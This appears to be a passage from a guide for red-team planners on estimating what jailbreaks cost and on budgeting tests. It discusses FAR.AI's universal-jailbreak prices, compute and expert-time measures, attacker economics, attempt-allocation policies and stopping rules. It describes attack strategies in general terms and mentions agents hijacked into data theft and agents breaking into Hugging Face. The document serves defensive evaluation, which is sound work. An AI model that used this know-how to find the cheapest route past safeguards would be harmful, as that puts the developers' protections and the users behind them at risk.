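A planner can also compare the price of an attack with an attacker's budget or likely gain, which is the idea behind the work factor. But an average over many requests, such as Gray Swan's one-attempt scores, is harder to convert into a price because some of the requests may never succeed.

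### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated in dollars what it would cost to find a *universal jailbreak*, which works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) sets the threshold at 75% of requests and covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The four main models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The testers used the companies' ordinary paid interfaces, so all four companies' safeguards were in place.

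The testers prepared 1,500 attack variants from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. Software put together 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. The variants carried 360 harmful requests, 72 per domain. Half the requests were technical, and outside experts had reviewed them. The other half were less technical but openly harmful.

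Trying every variant with every request on each of the four models would have taken 1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI instead tested in three stages and judged each combination of variant, model and domain separately.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage took 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full run, and only the variants that passed it went further.

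A screen like this saves money, but it can discard the attacks the testers are looking for. If attempts are independent, a variant that works on 75% of requests will pass the first stage about 97% of the time, and one that works on 10% will pass about 0.5% of the time. A planner who can't afford to test every attack fully can use the same method, as long as the first pass mark is well below the final one.

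### How far to trust the judge

An AI judge counted an attempt as a success only if the reply complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details FAR.AI had listed for that request. To check the judge, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies by hand, then reviewed every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts. The judge counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

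The judge's misses matter more here than its false alarms. In biology, it missed a third of the real successes, so a variant that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average and fall short of the 75% threshold. False alarms hardly matter because they would give a useless variant a score of only about 2%. Some variants did pass, since FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. But the judge could have rejected variants that worked on the newer models, so finding none for them in biology is weaker evidence than it would be with a more accurate judge.

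Nobody knows how many successful jailbreaks the judge would miss on Claude or GPT models, because the hand-labelled sample included only 200 replies from earlier versions of these models, and none was a real jailbreak.

The judge also didn't check whether the answers were correct. FAR.AI's prices are therefore for detailed, compliant answers, some of which may be wrong.

### Two different dollar figures

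FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two. It published two measures of cost, which are easy to confuse.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Found among 500 expert variants | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Average spend per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | None found |
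| Modelled cost, with a screen | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Modelled cost, without a screen | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | Over $14,200 |

The modelled costs for Grok and Gemini are ranges across four domains. In biology, where the random search found nothing for either model, the modelled cost is again over $14,200.

The *average spend* is what FAR.AI paid to use a model during the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is a tester's cost rather than an attacker's. It leaves out salaries and the work of building the tools, and it falls when many near-copies of one attack succeed, although an attacker needs only one.

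The *modelled cost* estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in a given domain. This hypothetical attacker has FAR.AI's tools and tries the variants in random order. She screens each one briefly, runs a more thorough test on those that pass, and stops when one passes that test too.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares an average spend with a figure from the model when it describes a gap "from $58 to more than $14,000". The technical report counts a jailbreak if it passes the threshold in at least one domain, and none passed in biology, so the announcement is also wrong to describe the $58 attack on Grok as working across every domain.

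About 6% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert relied on general experience and didn't tailor the variants to either model, so a skilled attacker would probably pay much less than an estimate based on the random search.

FAR.AI also ran the kind of control recommended earlier, sending each request ten times without disguise. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Repetition alone therefore can't explain most of the successful attacks.

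### The cost formula, term by term

In slightly simplified notation, FAR.AI's formula for the modelled cost is

cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*V* / *W*) × *D*.

- *c* is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the messages and what the company charges.
- *K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁) is the average number of attempts per variant. Every variant gets *K*₁ = 8 attempts in the screen. A share *s* of them pass, and these get further attempts up to a total of *K* = 103.
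- *V* / *W* is the number of variants the attacker can expect to try. *V* is the number in the pool, and *W* is the expected number that would pass both tests. To calculate *W*, FAR.AI multiplies each variant's chance of passing the screen by its chance of passing the longer test, then adds up the results.
- *D* is an adjustment for near-copies. It equals 1 if the successful variants have nothing in common, and rises as they share more building blocks.

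For example, suppose an attempt costs 3 cents, 10% of variants pass the screen, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests, and *D* is 1.5. The average variant takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the attacker expects to try 50 variants. The cost is $0.03 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $39. If she gave every variant all 103 attempts, she would pay about $232.

The adjustment for near-copies is the hardest term to justify, because an attacker who draws variants at random will find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated attacks. The adjustment makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of variants, which might not include the ingredient the near-copies share.

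### Where the 103 attempts come from

The longer test is meant to show that a variant's true success rate is above 75%. A good score on a few requests could be luck, so the attacker must decide how often she can tolerate a mistake. FAR.AI assumes she would accept a variant with a true rate of 75% at most 5% of the time, and a variant with a true rate of 85% at least 80% of the time.

If the true rate is *p*, the rate observed in *n* attempts varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Under the usual bell-curve approximation, a result has a 5% chance of being more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true rate, and an 80% chance of being no more than 0.842 below it. The pass mark therefore has to satisfy both

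pass mark = 0.75 + 1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / *n*)

and

pass mark = 0.85 − 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / *n*).

Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. The pass mark comes out at 82%, or 85 successes.

However, the cost formula uses a pass mark of 75%, or 78 successes. A variant with a true rate of exactly 75% would reach that mark nearly half the time, well above the intended 5%. A planner who uses the test should require 85 successes.

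The number of attempts depends heavily on the margin. To distinguish a 75% success rate from 80%, rather than from 85%, the attacker would need 441 attempts, and the modelled cost rises roughly in proportion. A real attacker may not care whether the method works on three-quarters of all similar requests. If she wants answers to five questions, she can stop once she has them.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When FAR.AI varied the screen from 1 to 30 attempts, the median cost across domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini, but Grok was cheaper to attack at every setting. A buyer can use the results to choose between those two models, but can't conclude much from a difference between $150 and $200.

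### What a search that finds nothing can show

If no variant succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI avoids this with the *rule of three*, a standard way to interpret a test with no successes.

Suppose an attack has a chance *p* of succeeding on each independent try. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

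(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 300 failures and no success, the success rate is probably below 1%.

FAR.AI applies the rule to variants instead of attempts. If none of 1,000 random variants is a universal jailbreak, probably no more than 0.3% of such variants are, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. This means setting *W* to 3 in the formula.

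That explains why the empty cells have a finite cost, but not why the cost is always $14,200. The price of an attempt should differ between models, because their developers charge different rates and their replies differ in length. The empty cells also seem to omit the saving from the screen, which cut the modelled cost by a factor of roughly 5 to 11 for the combinations where FAR.AI found a jailbreak. The empty cells show $14,200 with or without the screen.

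Timm and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely reason is that they calculated the figure from shared assumptions rather than each model's own results. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who doesn't screen, and almost no variant passes the screen, their formula would give about $1,100 ($14,200 × 8/103) for one who does. The gap between the strongest and weakest models would then be much less than a hundredfold. It is safer to read "over $14,200" as "none found" than as evidence that the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok are equally strong.

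Even if the $14,200 figure is correct, it is an average, so an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within the first $1,420. FAR.AI treats it as a minimum, stating with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. The variants also share building blocks, so 1,000 of them provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tries.

The rule also does not cover attacks outside the collection. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

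### Counting computation instead of dollars

Dollar prices change whenever a company changes its rates. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid this by counting the arithmetic operations an attack needs. For a model with *N* parameters (weights), processing *L* tokens takes about

2 × *N* × *L* operations.

A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens. The researchers add up the operations for the target, any model that helps write the attack, and the judge.

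They then plot a *risk-compute curve*. In each trial, an attacker pursues one harmful request for up to *λ* steps and stops at the first success. For each limit *λ*, the curve shows

risk(*λ*) = trials that succeed within *λ* steps / all trials

against

compute(*λ*) = average number of operations per trial within *λ* steps.

One useful summary is the *compute to 50% risk*, the value of compute(*λ*) at the lowest limit for which the risk reaches 50%. Suppose each step of a trial uses 10 trillion operations, and that of four trials, one succeeds at step 1, one at step 2, one at step 4 and one never. With a limit of two steps, two trials succeed, so the risk is 50%. The trials take 1, 2, 2 and 2 steps, an average of 1.75, so the compute to 50% risk is 17.5 trillion operations.

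Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this to three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The table compares the smallest and largest.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack: compute to 50% risk | 20 trillion | 400 trillion | 20-fold |
| Gradient attack: success within ten steps | 99% | 73% | |
| Template attack: compute to 50% risk | 8.2 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 2.8-fold |
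| Template attack: success within ten steps | 99% | 94% | |

A gradient attack uses the model's internal values to calculate a better message at each step, so the attacker needs the weights. A template attack puts the request into ready-made text. According to the paper, larger models are much better protected against the gradient attack but only slightly better protected against templates.

But much of the 20-fold increase comes from the size of the larger Qwen model. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the gradient attack needs about 15 times as many operations, even if the model is no more resistant to the attack. Greater resistance may account for only about a third more steps, though the lower success rate suggests that some of the resistance is real. The template attack's total, by contrast, understates the increase because it includes running a judge that is the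 same size whichever model is under attack.

The gradient attack also took little time in absolute terms. Running it on 200 requests took roughly 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most about three minutes per request. An attacker would hardly notice the difference between a few seconds and three minutes. A percentage increase in operations can make a defence look impressive even when the attack is still quick and inexpensive, so a planner should convert operations into time or money before drawing conclusions.

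Counting operations also requires the tester to know the target's size, which companies rarely publish for their leading models. The method suits open-weight models better. For a model that attackers can reach only through a paid interface, FAR.AI's approach of adding up what the attempts cost is more practical.

### Counting hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model in 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. On the later model, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

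The differences within a single model can be just as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A planner should therefore check which domain a published time refers to, because a company that protects its model well against biological misuse may have put little effort into preventing fraud.

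Hours are easy to understand and include the labour of a person who learns from each failure, which FAR.AI's prices leave out. At the $100 an hour used earlier for expert testers, seven hours would cost $700. The seven-hour figure is for a different model from those FAR.AI tested, but it shows how a skilled person might succeed for far less than $14,200 where random search fails.

Davies calls the time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that it depends partly on luck. Suppose two models are equally strong, and an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of the search. The two times would still differ by a factor of ten or more in nearly one pair out of five, and by a factor of 40 or more in about one out of 20. The gap between 10 minutes and seven hours therefore probably reflects a real difference in strength, but a tenfold gap from one search on each model would be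 weak evidence of one. Several testers working separately would give a better estimate.

The times also depend on who is testing. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Its team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then, and it improves with practice, so a difference between times from 2025 and 2026 may reflect changes in the testers as much as changes in the models.

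### What the attacker stands to gain

An attack that costs $200 is cheap for someone who can make $10,000 from it and pointless for someone who can make $50. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a profit-seeking attacker:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and developing the attack.

The streaming service could apply this to a gossip site that wants to publish endings. Suppose the site makes 1 cent per visitor and a leaked finale attracts 30,000 visitors, which would earn it $300. If the attack costs $150 to develop, the site makes a profit of $150. If a better filter raises the cost to $400, the site loses $100.

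That calculation assumes that the attack works only once. If the same message reveals the endings of 20 series, the site earns $6,000, which easily covers the $400. A red team should therefore price universal jailbreaks separately. The service could make the attack unprofitable again by detecting and blocking the message after the first leak, even if the filter is no harder to beat.

Carlini and colleagues use the model to explain why criminals have mostly attacked popular software. Developing an attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less than developing one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. If AI reduces the development cost, small targets become worth attacking too. A planner shouldn't assume that a little-known product is safe because attackers have ignored it so far.

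The same reasoning applies to how much an attacker spends on each victim. In one test, the researchers searched for passwords in a standard research collection of half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanner cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords. Language models cost about $60 to $100, but one found more than 600. The extra expense would be worthwhile for a criminal who could get more than about 40 cents for each password, if weeding out false alarms cost nothing.

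The paper also assumed that language models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, which was reasonable in May 2025 but soon became outdated. The blogger lucavauda revisited the paper's model in *Failure got cheap* in August 2026. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in a series of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total, or about $20 a run. lucavauda argues that at that price, the important question is how many attempts an attacker can afford.

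Attempts can also build on each other. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of their 17,600 recorded actions did not advance the attack, but one successful step let them read source code, where they found the next weakness. The formula at the start of this section assumes independent attempts, so it would overestimate the cost for an attacker who learns from earlier ones.

### Attackers the prices don't fit

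FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has its tools. Someone without them would have to collect the building blocks and write software to combine and test them, or pay someone to do it. Timm and colleagues accept that for such attackers the figures show only which models are harder to jailbreak, not what an attack would cost. Their formula also has no term for the risk of getting caught. A company might close an account that sends thousands of harmful requests, so a planner could add the cost of replacement accounts and lost time.

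Other omissions make the prices too high. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's replies, because running them for so many variants and requests would have cost too much. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. A model that resists FAR.AI's fixed collection of attacks may still fail against adaptive ones, as most of the 12 defences retested in 2025 did.

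An attacker may also have a choice of targets. If four chatbots could all give the same dangerous advice, an attacker would pick the cheapest to jailbreak, and strengthening the best-defended one would barely slow her down. But the streaming service's assistant is the only chatbot with access to the unaired finale, so making it harder to attack protects the secret, unless someone can get the script elsewhere.

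Many attackers aren't seeking profit. Carlini and colleagues leave out people who act from curiosity or ideology, people who want to disrupt a service, and spies who steal trade secrets or work for a government. For these attackers, the planner should compare what an attack requires with the time and money they have. The fan with a free evening would happily spend three hours getting an ending that nobody would pay for, and a violent group with $20,000 might think an attack was worth spending $14,200 on.

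## Dividing the budget and deciding when to stop

The streaming service's two testers have a fortnight, which isn't enough to try every attack on every plot secret. The planner has to decide how to divide their time and when they should stop. These choices affect the findings as well as the cost. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared attacks carried out over a conversation, first with a limit of 50 exchanges and then with a limit of 10. Some methods depended on the higher limit much more than others, so a published success rate partly reflects how much searching the testers could do.

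### Breadth or depth

A broad campaign tries many attacks on many parts of the system a few times each, while a deep one tries a few attacks many times. VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 test results for Claude Opus 4.6 shows what each approach can miss. A prompt injection attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th. Testers who spent their whole budget on the coding environment would have found nothing, and those who tried the graphical interface only once would have greatly underestimated the danger.

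Depth also brings diminishing returns. Eight independent attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would have been enough to reach 79%, so some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others.

The planner can allot more attempts to tasks that could cause more harm. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. A few attempts are enough for the email, but the theft is worth testing all 25 times, even if the first several attempts fail.

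### Known attacks or new ones

Known attacks are cheap, and testers can repeat them exactly on the next version of a system, but developers know about them too. When CAISI tested a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. A new attack that CAISI and AISI's red team developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers measured it on different tasks from the ones they used to develop it, so the higher rate wasn't the result of fitting the attack to the test. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

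A more recent campaign, AI4I (2026), had a similar result. It made roughly 50,000 attempts against each of several leading models with fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, and no more than 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that a model rewrote after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. At a true rate of 0.2%, about 3,000 template attempts per model would have shown that the rate was well below 1%, so most of the remaining 47,000 would have been better used elsewhere.

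Known attacks still deserve a small share of the budget, because an attacker can copy them for free. The planner can run them first, then give most of the testers' time to new attacks.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. If the streaming service has a strict and a lenient version of its assistant, the testers should develop attacks against the strict one and then try them on the lenient one.

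### Equal shares or shares that follow results

The simplest plan gives every kind of attack the same number of attempts, but testers can also shift attempts towards the kinds that are working. *RedTWIZ* (2025), written by a team in an Amazon red-teaming competition, compared the two approaches using seven attack strategies. The team first split 200 attempts equally among the strategies to learn about each target, then made 200 more under each of four rules for dividing them.

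| Rule for the second 200 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Best strategy so far, with a 30% chance of a random choice | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Best score, with a bonus for little-used strategies | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Random draws based on each strategy's record | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Following results made a large difference on Claude. On the other two models, where most of the strategies worked anyway, it made little difference.

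The gain came with reduced coverage. On Llama, the rule based on random draws used one strategy for 121 of its 200 attempts and never tried two of the seven, although one of those two had succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts under equal shares. This concentration is sensible in a competition that rewards successful attacks, but a developer learns little from exploiting the same weakness repeatedly.

The team chose the rule with a bonus because it spread attempts more evenly. For strategy *i*, the score is

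success rate + 2 × √(ln *n* / *nᵢ*),

where *n* is the total number of attempts so far and *nᵢ* is the number that used this strategy. Suppose that after 100 attempts, one strategy has succeeded 20 times out of 40 and another once out of 5. The first scores 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, and the second scores 0.2 + 1.92 = 2.12. The testers would try the second next, because five attempts are too few to dismiss it.

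A planner without software for allocating attempts can guarantee each strategy a minimum number. With seven strategies and 200 attempts, the planner could give each strategy 10 and divide the other 130 based on the results.

### Scheduling a library of attacks

Testers who have a large library of attacks need to decide which to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied this with 30 known attacks and a limit of five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. Each search ended at the first success. The researchers compared four policies:

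- *Past success rate* always uses the attacks in the same order, based on how often each worked on 50 earlier requests.
- *Language model's ranking* has GPT-4o choose an order for each request, using the past rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- *Updated rates* starts from the past rates and adjusts them as results come in.
- *Ranking with results* combines the language model's order with the results so far.

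The table shows the share of requests that succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For the last column, the researchers added Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text.

| Policy | Within one attempt | Within three | Within five | Within five, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rate | 36% | 69% | 77% | 19% |
| Language model's ranking | 39% | 74% | 79% | 28% |
| Updated rates | 43% | 69% | 78% | 25% |
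| Ranking with results | 44% | 74% | 80% | 35% |

Without Llama Guard, the language model's ranking added only two successes per 100 requests within five attempts, which could easily be luck. The ranking also used about 11,900 tokens per request, more than three times as many as the attacks, although about 90% of the ranking's tokens were cached, which usually makes them cheaper. The ranking is therefore most useful when attempts are limited, for example because the service locks accounts or an expert has to read every reply.

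Past success rates are misleading when the defence has changed since they were measured. With Llama Guard in place, success within five attempts fell from 77% to 19% for testers who kept trying attacks in the old order. The filter made the whole library less effective and also changed the ranking, so that the attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Policies that used new results or considered how each attack works recovered some of the loss.

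Updating is a disadvantage when the old record is still accurate. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fixed order succeeded at the first attempt on 92% of requests, compared with 86% using updated rates, because the updating policy used some first attempts to explore other attacks. A planner can keep the old order if the system hasn't changed, but should let new results alter it after any change to the model or its safeguards.

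Testers with no past results can still learn during the evaluation. On GPT-5.2 without Llama Guard, a random order succeeded on 19% of requests within five attempts, while a policy that learned only from its own results reached 64%.

### Working out an updated rate by hand

The updated-rates policy uses *Thompson sampling*. It represents what the testers know about each attack's success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, set the curve's shape and work roughly like counts of successes and failures. The distribution's mean is *α* / (*α* + *β*).

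For an attack with a past success rate *p*, the study started with

*α* = 5*p* + 1 and *β* = 5(1 − *p*) + 1.

The 5 makes the past record count as much as five new attempts, however many attempts it came from. The added 1s prevent an attack from starting with a rate of exactly 0% or 100%.

An attack with a past rate of 0.6 therefore starts at *α* = 4 and *β* = 3, or Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 4/7, about 0.57. Each success adds 1 to *α*, and each failure adds 1 to *β*. After two failures, the attack is at Beta(4, 5), with a mean of 4/9, about 0.44. It now ranks below an untried attack with a past rate of 0.5, which starts at Beta(3.5, 3.5).

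Before each new request, the policy draws one random number from every attack's curve and tries the attacks in order of those numbers, highest first, rather than in order of their means. The attack with two failures would still rank ahead of the untried one about 40% of the time, so a little bad luck doesn't eliminate it.

The strength of the past record greatly affects how much new results change the estimate. If the planner set it to 50 instead of 5, the same attack would start at Beta(31, 21), and two failures would lower its mean only from 0.60 to 0.57. A high strength suits a record from the same system, but a low one is better if a filter has been added since.

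### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Once the testers have chosen an attack, they need to know how many times to repeat it. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that ends part of a test when more repetitions would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool tracks a *credible interval*, the range that probably contains the true success rate, and stops when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. By default, the interval has a 97% probability of containing the true rate and must be less than 5 percentage points wide (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). The tool applies the rule both to repetitions of one test item and to whole groups of items.

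Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high scores. Each setting had about 200 items, each run ten times, for about 2,000 trials. The tests ran to the end, while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. It would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail scoring, the closest to counting successful attacks, it would have cut 59% to 84%.

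These were tests of ability, such as solving maths problems and writing, where the aim is to estimate an average. In red teaming, the most important result may be one rare success, which is the kind of result a precision rule is most likely to miss. By the usual bell-curve formula, the estimate for an attack that works 1% of the time would meet the 5-point target after about 75 independent tries, but there is a 47% chance that all 75 would fail.

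For this reason, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the real interval has to be less than 1 point wide. This safeguard is the part of the tool that matters most to a red team, but the main validation never triggered it because the lowest success rate there was about 5%.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, Pilditch set the safeguard to start at estimates below 10% in this test, instead of the default 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above the default threshold, so a planner who keeps the default might not get the safeguard in a case like this. Raising the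 threshold to 10% would be safer for a red-team campaign.

Two other limits matter for red teaming:

- The statistical model behind optstop never puts an item's success rate below 0.25%, so it can't show that an attack works less than once in 400 tries.
- The method assumes that the order of the trials doesn't matter. That is reasonable for replaying a fixed set of attacks in random order, but wrong for a tester who learns from each refusal.

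The planner can therefore use optstop for the repetitive part of a campaign and other rules for the search for new attacks. AISI suggests trying it first on a finished test, then running it alongside a full test, and only then letting it stop a live one.

Testers can also stop a campaign once they have enough results to settle the decision. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues propose matching the stopping rule to the purpose of the test. The streaming service's head of product has agreed to postpone the launch if more than two of 50 plot lines leak within ten attempts each. The third leak therefore postpones the launch, even if it comes on the first morning. For a pass, the testers have to complete all ten attempts on every plot line that hasn't leaked. Stopping at the third leak would leave the engineers with an incomplete list of repairs, though, so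 the planner may want to continue.

### From light probes to costly ones

Testers can save money by starting with the cheapest attack that might work. Tencent's automated tool, described earlier, does this. Yang and colleagues also have it report the total number of messages exchanged, so readers can see what the findings cost.

For example, suppose a direct question costs the streaming service $1 to send and check, a long conversation costs $10, and a session with an expert costs $400. Direct questions extract 20% of the plot secrets, and conversations extract a quarter of the rest, which leaves 60% for the expert. The average cost per secret is

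$1 + 0.8 × $10 + 0.6 × $400 = $249,

compared with $400 if the expert attacked every secret from the start. The testers should begin a new conversation at each level, because an earlier refusal may affect the next reply.

Tencent's rule of stopping after one confirmed instance of each type of weakness works well for a first pass, because the testers can then move on. But it loses two things the engineers will need.

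The first is how often the ending occurs. If a tester gets an ending on the third try and stops, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 84%, at 95% confidence. A leak that happens once in a hundred tries may be less urgent than one that happens almost every time.

Stopping also means the testers don't find variants, which are other messages that exploit the same weakness. An engineer who sees only one successful message may block its exact wording and leave the weakness in place. A later test that replays the same message would then wrongly indicate that the repair had worked.

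A small follow-up budget for each confirmed finding can recover much of this information. The testers could repeat the successful message 30 times to estimate its success rate to within about 18 percentage points, then try ten reworded versions. If the finding is serious, they should tell the engineers immediately and do the follow-up during the repair.

### How long to let an AI agent work

When the system under test is an AI agent, the planner also has to limit how long each attempt can last, usually with a token budget. If the agent runs out of tokens before finishing a harmful task, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the agent might have succeeded with more.

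AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that testing agents with a fixed token budget can seriously understate what they can do. On AISI's hacking challenges, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. No model with less than 30 million tokens completed a larger exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI also measured task length by the time a skilled person would need. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

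AISI explains that until late 2025, many models soon got stuck, so a larger token budget mostly added cost. In a later study of two simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. More tokens don't help on every task, though, and on a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

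The planner also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. A budget of 50 million tokens would allow 20 attempts of 2.5 million each. If the task needs at least 30 million, all 20 will fail, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the agent can't do it. Optstop wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it would precisely measure only how often the agent succeeds with 2.5 million tokens. It is better to use the tool to reduce the number of repetitions and use the remaining tokens for longer attempts.

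AISI recommends testing at several budgets and plotting the results. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final figure is only a lower bound. But some long runs waste money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, but ended a run early if a separate model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

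### Signs of stopping too early

The same kind of plot works for attacks on a chatbot. *Fair ASR* (2026) recommends reporting the share of requests that succeed within each number of attempts, and the average number used. Suppose the streaming service's testers extract 20% of the secrets within 10 attempts, 31% within 20 and 42% within 40. The share is still rising at 40 attempts, so they stopped too early. If the figures were 20%, 24% and 25%, another 40 attempts of the same kind would probably add little, although a different attack might extract more.

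Stopping early can also make a defence look better than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a model that finds relevant documents and was trained to resist attacks. The training seemed to make the model much safer when the attacker ran a small search, but the improvement was much smaller when the search was larger. A planner comparing two filters should therefore check whether the gap between them shrinks as the budget grows.

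Another sign is that testers are still finding new weaknesses. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use a simple estimate for software testing:

chance that the next report shows a new defect ≈ defects reported exactly once / all reports.

Suppose the testers have confirmed 40 leaks from 12 weaknesses, and eight of those weaknesses have appeared only once. The estimate is 8/40, so about one in five further leaks would come from a weakness the testers haven't seen yet. If only one weakness had appeared once, the estimate would be 1/40, or 2.5%.

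This figure, which the paper presents as a cautious upper bound, is cautious only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of samples. The estimate also assumes that reports come from ordinary users. A red team's reports reflect the attacks its testers chose, so a low figure means that more of the same attacks would find little new. If the testers stop after one instance of each weakness, the estimate will always be 100%, because every weakness will appear once. This is another reason for the follow-up repetitions.

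### Signs of stopping too late

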